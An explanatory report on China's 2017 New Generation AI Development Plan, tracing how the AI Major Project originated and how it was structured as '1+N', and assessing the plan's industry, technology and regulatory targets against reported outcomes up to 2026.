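# China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan and the origins of its AI Major Project

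## What is the AI Major Project, and who proposed it?

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan ("the 2017 plan") is a policy document on artificial intelligence (AI) that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. It sets goals up to 2030 and covers research, industry, education, law, public services and defence. The AI Major Project is a research programme that officials launched to carry out the plan. Through it, the central government gives grants to universities, institutes and companies for work on a set list of AI problems. The two are easy to confuse because both have "New Generation Artificial Intelligence" in their names. Only teams that won grants took part in the Major Project, although every ministry and province had a duty to act on the 2017 plan. The Ministry of Science and Technology's call for applications for 2018, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南*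 (2018), offered about 870 million yuan of central money for 16 research tasks. Each project could include at most ten institutions and would run for three to five years.

### A State Council order and a megaproject

The 2017 plan's reference number is Guofa [2017] No. 35. *Guofa*, short for "issued by the State Council", marks documents that the State Council sends out in its own name. In a one-sentence covering notice to *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council tells all provincial-level governments, all ministries and all institutions directly under it to implement the plan carefully. The Chinese text, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), is dated 8 July 2017, and the government's website published it on 20 July.

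A document of this kind has the force of an order from a superior, but it is not a law and the legislature does not vote on it. This matters in China because a ministry has the same rank as a province and cannot give it binding orders, while the State Council ranks above both.

A megaproject is a large research programme that the central government plans around a national goal and carries out through many projects, each with its own grant. The government first chooses the result it wants and then works out what research is needed, whereas ordinary research funding mostly supports good proposals as they come in. The State Council's *“十三五”国家科技创新规划* (2016), the five-year plan for science and technology up to 2020, describes such programmes as a way to pool scientific resources and leap ahead in chosen fields.

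China planned a first group of 16 megaprojects in 2006, to finish by 2020. The five-year science plan lists 13 of them, with quite concrete targets. Engineers were to get the C919 airliner into the air and certified, connect a 200-megawatt gas-cooled nuclear reactor to the grid in 2017, build etching machines for 14-nanometre chips, and have the technology ready for commercial 5G service in 2020. *Major science innovation projects set for this year* (Zhang, 2017) reports figures that Wan Gang, then the minister of science and technology, gave at a press conference. Wan said China had put more than 180 billion yuan (about $26 billion) into ten civilian megaprojects between 2011 and 2015, and that 240,000 researchers had taken part. He credited the ten with 1.42 trillion yuan in revenue, but that is the ministry's estimate of its own programmes' success, and revenue is not the same as return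 on investment.

The five-year science plan, which the State Council issued on 28 July 2016, also announced a second group of projects, Science and Technology Innovation 2030, to run until 2030. Six of the 15 were research projects: aircraft engines and gas turbines, a deep-sea station, quantum communication and computing, brain science, cybersecurity, and deep-space exploration. The other nine were engineering projects, on subjects from seeds and clean coal to smart grids, big data, robots and new materials. The government would start each project when it was ready, without waiting for the others.

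AI was not one of the 15, though some of them covered parts of it. The brain project included brain-inspired computing, one engineering project dealt with big data and another with robots. The five-year science plan also had a short entry on AI among ten topics in information technology, well below the level of a megaproject. According to a note under the list of 15, the State Council would adjust the group over time and pick further major tasks in fields such as deep-earth exploration and AI. AI was therefore officially a candidate in late July 2016, but it had no programme, budget or start date.

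### From "Internet Plus" to "AI 2.0"

The government already had an AI policy by then, a three-year plan published in May 2016. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later translated it as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The plan was one branch of "Internet Plus", a State Council campaign from 2015 to spread internet technology through the rest of the economy.

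It was mainly a plan for industry. Of its nine groups of projects, two dealt with core technology and shared data and computing platforms. The other seven dealt with products: smart homes, vehicles, drones and other unmanned systems, security equipment, terminals such as phones, wearable devices, and robots. By 2018, China was to have an AI market "measured at the 100-billion level" and match the rest of the world overall in technology and industry. The money was to come from existing budget lines, venture capital and bonds. The plan included some research, such as work on deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data), but no new national research programme.

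That idea came from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body of elected engineers, called academicians, who advise the government. The Academy had already studied intelligent cities, big data and intelligent manufacturing, and in 2016 its members were promoting what they called "AI 2.0". The term is most closely associated with the computer scientist Pan Yunhe. According to the Ministry of Education (2018), Pan was president of Zhejiang University from 1995 to 2006 and then executive vice president of the Academy until 2014.

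Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, defined AI 2.0 as a new generation of AI based on a new information environment and new goals. AI had suffered three big setbacks in 60 years, and Pan attributed all of them to a poor fit between the research and the information available at the time. One example was a government programme of the sort China was about to consider. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry set out to build a "fifth-generation" computer that could reason, but by 1992 it had spent 850 million dollars without solving the key technical problems. Pan concluded that innovation and software should lead, with hardware in support. Pan also argued that by 2016 phones, sensors and the internet had changed the information environment so much that AI research needed new aims.

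Pan proposed five:

- **Big-data intelligence**, which turns large amounts of data into usable knowledge.
- **Crowd intelligence**, which organises many people over the internet to solve a problem. Pan's example was EyeWire, a game in which 165,000 volunteers helped to trace nerve cells in the retina.
- **Cross-media intelligence**, which combines text, images, sound and video.
- **Hybrid-augmented intelligence**, in which people and machines work as one system, as in robot-assisted surgery.
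- **Autonomous systems**, such as driverless vehicles and automated factories. Pan thought these a better bet than robots modelled on people or animals.

This list is the best documentary link between the Academy and the Major Project. Its five directions also appear in the 2017 plan, and the Ministry of Science and Technology used them in 2018 to define the Major Project's purpose. Pan (2018) also presented the plan's research priorities in these terms in *2018 special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*. The 2016 paper is weaker evidence on timing, because its final version cites a web page that Pan consulted on 10 December 2016, months after the Academy's members had taken their case to the leadership.

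### The proposal of July 2016

The main official account of the project's origins comes from Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, who briefed reporters on 21 July 2017, the day after the plan's release. The State Council Information Office (2017) published the transcript. Li said that in July 2016 a group of academicians, including Xu Kuangdi, a former mayor of Shanghai and former president of the Academy of Engineering, had put forward a "proposal to launch a major Chinese AI science and technology programme". The central leadership quickly accepted it and decided to draw up a development plan for new-generation AI and to carry out a major research project.

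"Quickly" seems accurate, because at most two months passed between the proposal and the government's request for a strategy. On 1 September 2016 the Academy met to set up an expert committee and discuss planning for what Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) called China's "Artificial Intelligent Project 2.0". According to Fudan, the idea already had top-level approval, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) had asked the Academy to draft a medium- and long-term AI strategy up to 2030.

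In Li's brief account, Vice Premier Liu Yandong was directly in charge of the drafting. MOST, the National Development and Reform Commission (the government's economic planning agency) and the Academy of Engineering wrote the text with other bodies, building on the Academy's earlier research. Several hundred experts took part, some from companies. The Politburo Standing Committee (the handful of leaders at the top of the Communist Party) and an executive meeting of the State Council then approved the draft. A document about research and industrial policy does not need the Standing Committee's approval, so this is a fair sign of how much weight the leadership gave it.

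AI's addition to the list of megaprojects is harder to date. Zhang reported that on 11 March 2017 Wan Gang still spoke of 15 projects and said all of them would start that year. On 21 July Li told reporters that the leadership had decided to add the AI project and that "now there are 16". The public count therefore changed between those two dates. The leadership may have made the decision earlier, since Wan could have been using the published number and, by Li's account, it had wanted some kind of AI project since the previous summer.

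In December 2016, seven months before the 2017 plan came out, five teams at Shanghai Jiao Tong University merged into a new research centre to prepare for the "national major project AI 2.0". The source is *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目“基于跨媒体知识图谱的因果计算”项目启动暨实施方案论证会召开*, the university's notice about a grant that the centre's director later won.

So the request for a research programme came first, and the broad plan developed from it. People who read only the 2017 plan tend to assume that the government chose a strategy first and then designed a research project to serve it. The order is not certain, because Li gave only the title of the academicians' proposal, and its text may have asked for a wider policy. The idea was being discussed at the time. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Expert Calls for Long-term Blueprint for China's AI Industry* (2016) reported that on 26 August 2016 Tan Tieniu, vice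 president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, publicly called for a plan to guide AI research for a decade or longer.

Li did not explain why a proposal for research turned into a plan for nearly everything. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) offered a bureaucratic reason. Triolo and Webster saw MOST, a ministry losing influence, as the driving force, because the plan tied AI to almost every other science programme and called for a new office inside MOST to promote it. Creemers added that Chinese plans need consensus among many agencies, and that some passages were there to satisfy them. He called the result "not a moonshot" because it had dozens of goals instead of a single clear one. These are outsiders' inferences from the text and from how Chinese ministries usually work, without inside testimony, but they fit the known sequence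 of events. A research programme mainly concerns scientists and the ministry that funds them, while a State Council plan gives every agency a reason to want its own paragraph. MOST's leaders still gave priority to the research programme. When Chen, Yu and Hu, in *科技部副部长解读我国首个人工智能发展规划*, asked Vice Minister Wang Zhigang how the ministry would carry out the plan, he named the launch of the Major Project first.

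### AlphaGo and the White House

Many accounts of Chinese AI policy begin in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. That starting point has some merit, because the match took place four months before the academicians' proposal and Chinese scientists used it to argue for state support. *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (2016), a set of recommendations for developing AI in China published in a Chinese science journal that spring, opens with the score. Pan also discussed AlphaGo, but among many other topics, including the roughly 140 AI start-ups that large technology companies had bought since 2011.

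AI was already on the government's agenda before the match, however. The State Council's 2015 "Internet Plus" guidelines mentioned it. *弱人工智能+”时代来了* (2016), an interview in the same issue of that journal, reported that the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments were already working hard on the three-year AI plan. Li did not mention AlphaGo at the briefing, and no document from the academicians or from the officials who accepted their proposal gives the match as a reason. Still, the match probably made the academicians' case easier to win, and it may explain why they made it that summer.

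The case for American policy reports as the trigger is weaker because of the dates. The White House report that drew attention in China was the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which noted that China had overtaken the United States in journal articles mentioning deep learning. *Tech savvies' views on China's AI 'fever'* (Liu, 2016) described it on 24 October 2016 as recently published. By then the academicians had made their proposal, the leadership had accepted it and the Academy of Engineering had been at work for weeks.

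The report could still have influenced the drafting, which continued until the following summer. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan's opening pages call AI "a new focus of international competition" and point to the strategies that developed countries were releasing. Li denied that China meant to challenge any particular country. But when a *Financial Times* reporter asked about Google and Amazon, Li said that the drafters had studied other countries' AI plans and the methods of large foreign companies, and that they were most struck by how much those companies would pay for talented people.

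## What did the plan promise for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and what was achieved?

The 2017 plan sets goals in technology, industry and rules for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The table condenses them from DigiChina's translation.

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technology** | Keep pace with the advanced world level | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; a world lead in some technologies and applications | A world lead overall; China is the world's main AI innovation centre |
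| **Industry** | Core industry above 150 billion yuan; related industries above 1 trillion | Core industry above 400 billion yuan; related industries above 5 trillion | Core industry above 1 trillion yuan; related industries above 10 trillion |
| **Rules** | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas | First AI laws and a capacity to assess and control AI safety | A fuller system of laws, ethical norms and policies |

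The core industry means firms whose main business is AI, and the related industries are the wider group the drafters expected AI to drive. The core-industry figures imply growth of about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20% a year from 2025 to 2030. The rates for the related industries are 38% and then 15%, so the drafters seem to have expected AI to spread fastest through the rest of the economy in the early 2020s.

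The State Council wanted AI to be widely used in manufacturing, medicine, cities, agriculture and national defence by 2025. The 2030 goals also include defence, but set no figure for it.

Only the industry goals have numbers. Anyone can check whether a regulation exists, but not whether a system of rules is "more comprehensive" than before. "World-leading" can't be tested because the goals include no benchmark or rival country for comparison. The 2025 goal of leading in "some technologies" is especially weak, because the plan's opening pages already describe Chinese speech and image recognition as leading the world in 2017.

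Even the best-known goal is ambiguous. DigiChina's translators wrote that China would become "the world's primary AI innovation center", but Chinese has no articles, and the phrase Vice Minister Wang Zhigang used in the interview with Chen, Yu and Hu could also mean one of the world's main centres.

### The industry targets

On the official count, China met all three core-industry targets early. The count comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Xinhua (2021) gave CAICT's figure for 2020 as 303.1 billion yuan, twice the target. Growth that year was 15.1%, so on the same count the industry had passed 150 billion by 2019 at the latest. (Xinhua wrote of the "AI industry", without the word "core", so the comparison assumes that the two are the same.)

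The core industry had passed the 2025 target by 2024, when it exceeded 900 billion yuan, according to CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026). In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, put the 2025 figure at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and above the 2030 target. It works out to growth of roughly 32% a year since 2020, compared with 22% in the plan.

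How much these numbers mean depends on what CAICT counts. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) describes an industry that includes basic infrastructure, models and applications in particular sectors, with applications making up 55%. Applications are the hardest part to define. A carmaker or phone company may sell AI features along with much else, and the plan's goals include no rule for how much of its sales to count as AI.

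Other sources have defined the core industry very differently. Synced's *Shenzhen AI Industry Association White Paper* (2021) gives 325.1 billion yuan for 2020, close to CAICT's figure. But iiMedia's *2020年中国新基建时代人工智能产业发展报告* puts the core industry at just over 51 billion yuan in 2019, whereas CAICT's numbers imply about 263 billion for that year. By iiMedia's count, the industry would have had to triple within a year to reach the 2020 target.

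*China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (Ma, 2026) reported that the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) put the core AI sector's 2025 revenue at 4.77 trillion yuan. That is four times the figure from CAICT, which belongs to the same ministry. Beijing's figure also conflicts with CAICT's. *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025) valued the capital's core industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, half the national total. That implies about 700 billion for the country, well below the 900 billion that CAICT later published.

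It is still fair to say the 2025 core target was met, because CAICT's figure is so far above 400 billion yuan that only a very narrow definition would bring it below the target. The 2020 result is less certain because the margin was smaller.

The goals for related industries are much harder to judge. Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026) reports that Zheng Shanjie, head of the National Development and Reform Commission, said in March 2026 that AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, the same figure as the 2017 plan's target. CCID forecasts 12.6 trillion yuan in 2030 for the core alone. The core cannot be larger than the wider group that includes it, so unless the two forecasts assume very different growth, Zheng and CCID are using different categories.

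### What drove the growth

Meeting a target does not show that the plan was the reason. Xinhua's *China's AI industry scale exceeds US$40bil in 2020* (2021) reported CAICT's estimate that the AI industry grew by 12% worldwide in 2020 and by 15% in China. Only the three-percentage-point difference needs an explanation specific to China, and the plan is just one candidate. Another is that China's whole economy grew that year while most others shrank.

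The timing of the growth also suggests that the plan was not its main cause. Growth was 15% in 2020, 24% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, but one might expect the plan to have had its greatest effect in the years after ministries and provinces began to act on it. The faster growth came with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and no such chatbot existed when the State Council approved the plan. Customers of China's public cloud services processed 114 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) with these models in 2024, according to the market research firm IDC, and CAICT expected them to process about 2,000 trillion in 2025.

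The plan's 2020 target for the AI industry was half of what CAICT later counted, so the drafters were cautious or had a narrower definition of the industry in mind.

A target also gives people a reason to call things AI. Tan Tieniu, by then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned the standing committee of China's legislature that some local governments, companies and venture funds had "swarmed like bees" into AI, and that some organisations used the label to gain improper benefits (Tan, 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). Tan blamed the excitement after AlphaGo's victory, another cause that is hard to separate from the plan.

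The plan may still have mattered. Tan also listed central ministries and local governments, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, that had issued their own AI policies, and those policies may well have brought firms money and customers. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare firms or cities that received such support with similar ones that did not, rather than rely on national totals.

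### How close China came to the technological lead

The plan's goal for 2020 was to keep pace with the advanced level. Tan's lecture to Chinese lawmakers, given about halfway to that deadline, is useful because Tan had little reason to play down the country's progress to them. China published the most AI papers in the world but ranked 34th by field-adjusted citation impact. It had 1,040 AI companies, compared with 2,039 in the United States, and a little over 50,000 AI professionals, compared with 850,000. No Chinese company was among the top ten in a ranking of AI chip makers. Tan said China was still following others in frontier theory.

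By 2020 the research gap had narrowed. Tsinghua University's *人工智能发展报告 2020*, which covers 2011 to 2020, placed Chinese research output just behind America's in more than ten subfields, including machine learning and language processing. China led in papers on multimedia and the internet of things, and trailed in robotics, computer graphics and the theory of computation. *人工智能全球之势* (2021), a Chinese digest of Stanford University's AI Index, reported that in 2020 China overtook the United States for the first time in citations of AI journal articles. But American conference papers had been cited far more throughout the decade, and AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. The phrase "in step" defensibly describes Chinese AI research in 2020, but it would have overstated China's position in chips.

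For 2025, officials usually cite the number of models China has released. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reports that China had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models by July 2025, or 40%. This count is weak evidence of quality, since it includes small variants on the same footing as leading systems. Li's statement that Chinese open-source models ranked first in worldwide downloads is better evidence, because developers choose what to download. But most of the most capable American models are not open for download, so the ranking leaves out China's strongest competitors.

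CAICT's January 2026 report lists five Chinese families of leading language models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Doubao, Kimi and GLM) and four American ones (GPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude), but its examples of models that led progress are American. The institute says that Google's Gemini 3 set a new technical standard for depth of reasoning, and that three Chinese models with about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) brought no leap in ability like that of OpenAI's o1. These remarks point to an American lead at the start of 2026, though they do not measure its size.

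China's strongest claim to a breakthrough is in training methods. According to CAICT, GRPO, an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had become the most widely used method of reinforcement learning for large models, in which a model improves by trial and reward. GRPO is more an advance in technique than in what the plan called "basic theory", but developers elsewhere adopted it, which is a stronger sign of leadership than any count of papers.

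The models were also used on a large scale. Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, processed 30 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, compared with Google's 42 trillion.

Hardware remained the weak point. CAICT's passage on the largest computing clusters covers American projects, such as the 230,000-chip Nvidia cluster at Elon Musk's xAI, and plans in the Gulf and India, but no Chinese cluster of that size. The institute found that some Chinese chips ran a DeepSeek model about as accurately as Nvidia's, but similar accuracy doesn't imply similar speed, and running a finished model is less demanding than training a new one. So China has arguably met its 2025 goal of leading in some areas, but in early 2026 it was still some way from its 2030 goal of leading overall.

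### Rules for AI

The goal for 2020 was modest, and China nominally met the ethics part in June 2019, when an expert committee under MOST published eight principles for responsible AI. The principles had no legal force. Regulations took longer. In 2017 Wang Zhigang had told Chen, Yu and Hu that the government would concentrate on safety regulations for self-driving vehicles and service robots, and a year later Tan still thought work on AI laws needed to speed up.

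Most binding rules came after 2020. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies whose public services could sway opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Shanghai's science and technology commission (STCSM) counted 137 large models in the city that had passed the filing process. This is the best evidence for the "capacity to assess and control" that the plan set as a goal for 2025. It shows that officials examine models before release, but not that they could detect or stop a dangerous one.

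China had no general AI law by then. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), issued that August, treats AI legislation as work still to "advance" and calls for improvements to the existing assessment and filing systems. Self-driving vehicles were one of Wang's two priorities in 2017, and in the current five-year plan, translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government again promises to move forward with legislation on "intelligent driving". The 2025 goal was only the "initial establishment" of laws and regulations, and China's regulations for particular services met that wording.

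### AI Plus and the current five-year plan

The State Council document of August 2025, usually called the "AI Plus" opinions, was issued as Guofa [2025] No. 11, so it has the same standing as the 2017 plan. Its goals concern the use of AI, which China is to have integrated deeply into six fields by 2027: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The adoption rate of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" (agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own) is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035, China is to have become a "smart society".

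These percentages are more specific than "world-leading", but the opinions do not say what they are percentages of. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, took them to mean percentages of people. The opinions list AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots and wearables among the new terminals. If owning one AI phone is enough, the country could get most of the way to 90% as people replace their old phones. The target would be much harder to meet if it counted businesses. By Li's figures, just over 30% of manufacturers with a turnover of at least 20 million yuan used any AI at the end of 2025.

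The legislature approved the five-year plan in March 2026, according to USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), a publication of a US congressional commission. The plan has 20 headline indicators, none of which is about AI. The nearest is the share of core digital industries in the economy, which is to rise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030. The government marks that figure as "anticipatory", meaning that it expects the market to deliver it, while targets for grain and clean air are "binding". DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that this is the first five-year plan since the current type of AI became popular and since the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The plan reflects both changes in its calls for studies on building very large computing clusters, for hardware and software under China's own control, and for exploring routes to "general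 AI".

The newer goals have not replaced those of 2017. The AI Plus opinions neither set a new target for technological leadership nor revoke the old one. Zheng still used the 10-trillion-yuan figure in 2026, and officials repeated the 2030 goal in that year's call for applications to the Major Project. But the old core-industry target is no longer an incentive, because China has already passed it, and local governments have begun to plan around the new measures. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) adopts the 90% adoption rate for 2030. Its industry target of 250 billion yuan is for the "core industries of the intelligent economy", a category from the AI Plus opinions.

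## What did "1+N" mean, and how was the megaproject meant to carry the plan?

The Major Project is the last of the six groups of tasks in the 2017 plan, and the State Council gave it only four paragraphs. The plan set up a "1+N" cluster of AI projects. The "1" is the Major Project, which forms the core, and the "N" is the supporting AI research under other existing national programmes. The plan does not give a value for N.

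The State Council defines the "N" in "1+N" as AI research and development projects within national programmes. Vice Minister Li Meng described it in much the same way at the State Council Information Office's July 2017 briefing. People often take "1+N" to mean one national plan plus the many AI policies that ministries and provinces issued afterwards, but the Chinese term, *xiangmu qun*, means a cluster of projects. DigiChina's English version makes this misreading easier by translating the term vaguely as "AI program".

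### What the "1" contained

The Major Project covered basic theory and "key common technologies", meaning methods that many different products can use. The State Council named five fields of theory and a technology to go with each. The five fields are Pan Yunhe's five directions under slightly different names.

| Direction | Theory | Matching technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Big data intelligence** | How machines can learn from data that nobody has labelled, and use it to make decisions | Knowledge engines that collect facts automatically and link billions of entries |
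| **Cross-media perception** | How machines can see, hear and follow speech in real surroundings | Tools that put text, images and sound into a common form and reason across them |
| **Hybrid enhanced intelligence** | How people and machines can learn and judge situations together, including through brain-computer links | Computing designs and sensors for shared work, such as a car that a person and a computer drive together |
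| **Swarm intelligence** | How to organise and reward large groups that solve problems over the internet | Systems for pooling knowledge from some ten million participants across the country |
| **Autonomous control and decision-making** | How unmanned machines can sense their surroundings, coordinate and choose what to do | Control and navigation for drones, robots, and self-driving cars, ships and trains |

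The "swarm" is made up of people, and Pan's own English term was "crowd intelligence".

The "1" names only some of the eight fields of theory and eight common technologies listed elsewhere in the plan. It omits advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing from the theories, and AI chips, language processing and virtual reality from the technologies. Both of its lists end with the Chinese for "and so on", so officials could add to them. Machine learning and language processing turned out to be the fields closest to today's chatbots, but in 2017 the drafters did not make either a headline subject of the Major Project. Big data intelligence did include language understanding.

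How far the drafters were aiming at human-like AI is debatable. China Brief (2025) reads the plan's theory agenda as making "generalizable intelligence" a core research target, and cites a line about AI with strong powers of generalisation. That line comes from the passage on advanced machine learning, where generalisation usually means coping with new examples of a familiar task. The plan's box on big data intelligence supports this reading better, since it lists mathematical models for "general AI", but that is one item among dozens. Li also told reporters that the usual international estimate for AI close to human intelligence was around 2050, two decades after the plan's last deadline.

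The Major Project was also meant to release its theory and common technology as open source. DigiChina's translators translated this as a research topic, "open-source shared AI", but the original Chinese is an instruction to share the results. The State Council set no deadline for sharing and no rule on what teams could keep back. The project also had to keep forecasting how AI would develop, and to study AI's effects on the economy and society and how the government should respond.

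### What the "N" contained

Chips were the most obvious gap in the "1", and two megaprojects from 2006 were meant to fill it. One dealt with core electronic devices, high-end chips and basic software, and the other with chip-making equipment. Both would now support AI hardware and software.

The next group consisted of other megaprojects in Science and Technology Innovation 2030. The drafters wanted faster research on brain science, quantum computing, robots and smart manufacturing, and big data to support breakthroughs in AI. DigiChina's translation reverses this relationship and has AI supporting breakthroughs in the other fields, so English readers could easily think the Major Project was meant to serve the rest of Chinese science.

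Two general funding programmes also belonged to the "N". The National Key Research and Development Plan, which pays for applied research on set topics, would continue its work on high-performance computing and spend more on AI-related technology. The National Natural Science Foundation, which mostly backs ideas that scientists propose themselves, would support interdisciplinary research and "free exploration".

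The remaining programmes were mainly places to try AI out. They included the deep-sea station, health care, smart cities and farm machinery.

### How the parts would work together

A driverless tractor, for example, is close to one of the farming applications in the plan. A university team with a Major Project grant would work out how an unmanned vehicle perceives a field and plans its route, and publish the software. A team under the chip megaproject would develop a processor to run it. The farm machinery programme would then pay for trials on real land, and a manufacturer would build and sell the tractor.

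The drafters also wanted the steps to run in reverse, with researchers learning from trials what to improve. They wanted research, applications and industry to advance together. Under the plan's "market-dominant" principle, companies would play the main role in choosing technical routes and setting product standards. Li said the government would do the core, major and forward-looking work and leave the rest to companies.

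The design therefore depended on sharing results. If a grant winner kept its software private, other programmes would have to develop it again, and the Major Project would be just one more source of grants. The State Council asked the other programmes to share their basic AI research too.

The boundary between the "1" and the "N" was less clear than this. The State Council told officials to define the boundaries between tasks clearly, but at the briefing Qin Yong, who ran MOST's high-technology department, said that the Major Project would extend from basic theory to technical platforms and possible applications. By that description, a team working on tractors could have sought funding under either the "1" or the "N".

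### Who would run it

A leading small group for reform of the science and technology system was at the top. It would decide on major tasks and policies, promote AI legislation and supervise the ministries. Such groups bring together senior officials from several agencies. Triolo and Webster, writing in Creemers and colleagues, counted this one among the bodies through which Xi Jinping exercises power.

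MOST would run the Major Project together with other ministries, through an existing interministerial conference on national research programmes. A new office inside MOST would carry out the plan as a whole. The State Council also wanted a new strategic advisory committee to study long-term questions and assess major decisions. MOST was thus the main organisational link between the plan and the Major Project, with day-to-day charge of both.

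The plan required officials to divide its work into tasks, each with a responsible body and a schedule, and to write implementation plans for each year and each stage. It also provided for annual reviews and a mid-term review, after which officials could change the plan and its projects to suit new technology. The Major Project would have its own regular assessments. These provisions are sensible for a 13-year plan in a fast-moving field, but the State Council did not set a date for the mid-term review, choose a reviewer or require anyone to publish the findings.

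### Money, scope and rank

The plan's section on resources begins with an instruction to make full use of existing funds and facilities. It promises more government money but gives no amount for either the plan or the Major Project. Existing government investment funds would back suitable AI projects, leading companies would set up AI funds (DigiChina's translation has "bases"), and venture capital would provide more money. Li said such investors would also help pay for the Major Project.

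This had some substance because many funds already existed. Singer and Sheehan (2025) report in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that governments in China created an average of 238 venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018. They think the plan was new in directing this system toward AI. They also report that China's share of the world's investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. The plan can explain at most part of that rise, since it came out more than halfway through 2017. Venture funds are a poor substitute for grants in basic theory because investors want a product to sell.

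The plan's scope was a bigger difficulty. Of the six groups of tasks, only the Major Project and the "innovation system" are mainly about research. The other four cover the economy, society, defence and infrastructure, and later parts of the plan add tax breaks, technical standards, retraining for workers and programming lessons in schools. A research grant can produce software that reads X-rays, but hospitals still need money to buy it and rules for using it. The State Council's wording fits this limit, since it made the Major Project the core of the research cluster rather than of the whole plan.

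MOST also had to coordinate ministries that it could not command. It had leverage within research because it controlled most of the central government's research money, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), but elsewhere it was a fairly small ministry with "the nominal lead". The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) was equally influential and could quickly give AI companies its own grants.

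Other ministries had reasons not to follow. Ding (2018) notes in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that the three-year AI plan of 2016 had put four agencies in charge: MOST, the NDRC, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. The 2017 plan gave MOST an office and did not mention the other three. Five months later the industry ministry issued its own three-year action plan for AI. Singer and Sheehan describe the internet regulator as the dominant force in technology regulation between 2020 and 2022, with MOST "clearly secondary". The leading small group could in principle have settled such contests, but the plan has no procedure for dealing with a ministry that acts on its own.

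In 2004, while officials were drafting the programme that produced the first 16 megaprojects, prominent Chinese scientists criticised it in a special issue of *Nature*. Ding notes that critics have accused megaprojects of taking money from research that scientists choose themselves, and of repackaging existing programmes. The "N" partly addresses the complaint about choice because it includes the Natural Science Foundation, and the plan also promises support for exploratory research on which experts disagree. But the Academy of Engineering had chosen the five directions in 2016, and officials were about to build a programme around them that could run until 2030.

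### A signal or a programme?

Many analysts think the plan worked mainly by telling local governments and companies what the leadership wanted. *Beijing's AI Strategy*, by Lorand Laskai of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares it to a manifesto about the future. Matt Sheehan's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (MacroPolo, 2018) gives the fullest early version of the argument. It contrasts the plan with China's high-speed railways, which central officials designed and state companies built. The AI plan was instead a "wish list" with hundreds of items, from smart fisheries to parcel sorting. Mayors who wanted promotion could pick items that suited their city and pay for them with subsidies and public contracts.

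The sums support Sheehan. One development zone in Nanjing was putting 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund, about nine times what the Major Project's first call for applications offered nationwide. Investment and grants are different kinds of money, but the gap is still large.

Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, goes further and calls the strategy a "loose slogan". By Zeng's count, 14 provinces had already issued 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, so Beijing was raising local policies to the national level. After the national plan was released, 11 provinces set 2020 targets for their core AI industries that totaled 344 billion yuan, more than twice the national target of 150 billion. The provinces probably would not have exceeded the national target by so much if the central government had been assigning quotas.

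Zeng's evidence on who came first is less convincing. One of the main examples is a Guangdong plan for intelligent manufacturing, which many people would not call an AI plan. The account also does not fit the Major Project, which began with a proposal from national academicians and had no provincial model.

The Major Project can be seen as a real programme because it had a defined subject, a ministry in charge and a way to spend money, since Li told reporters that the leadership had approved it and that a call for applications would follow. Ding, citing a Chinese media report, says it was designated a megaproject in February 2017, and adds that this status brings substantial funding. If that date is right, the research programme had official standing five months before the plan was issued. Elsa Kania, one of DigiChina's translators, saw "an extensive and detailed agenda" with significant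 funding behind it. The plan is detailed, but it gives no funding figure.

Even Sheehan made exceptions for work on AI chips and for the military parts of the plan, which he thought were more top-down. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly describe different parts of the plan. "Signal" is the better description of the plan as a whole, but it does not fit the "1", and it fits only some of the "N", because ministries were already funding much of that research.

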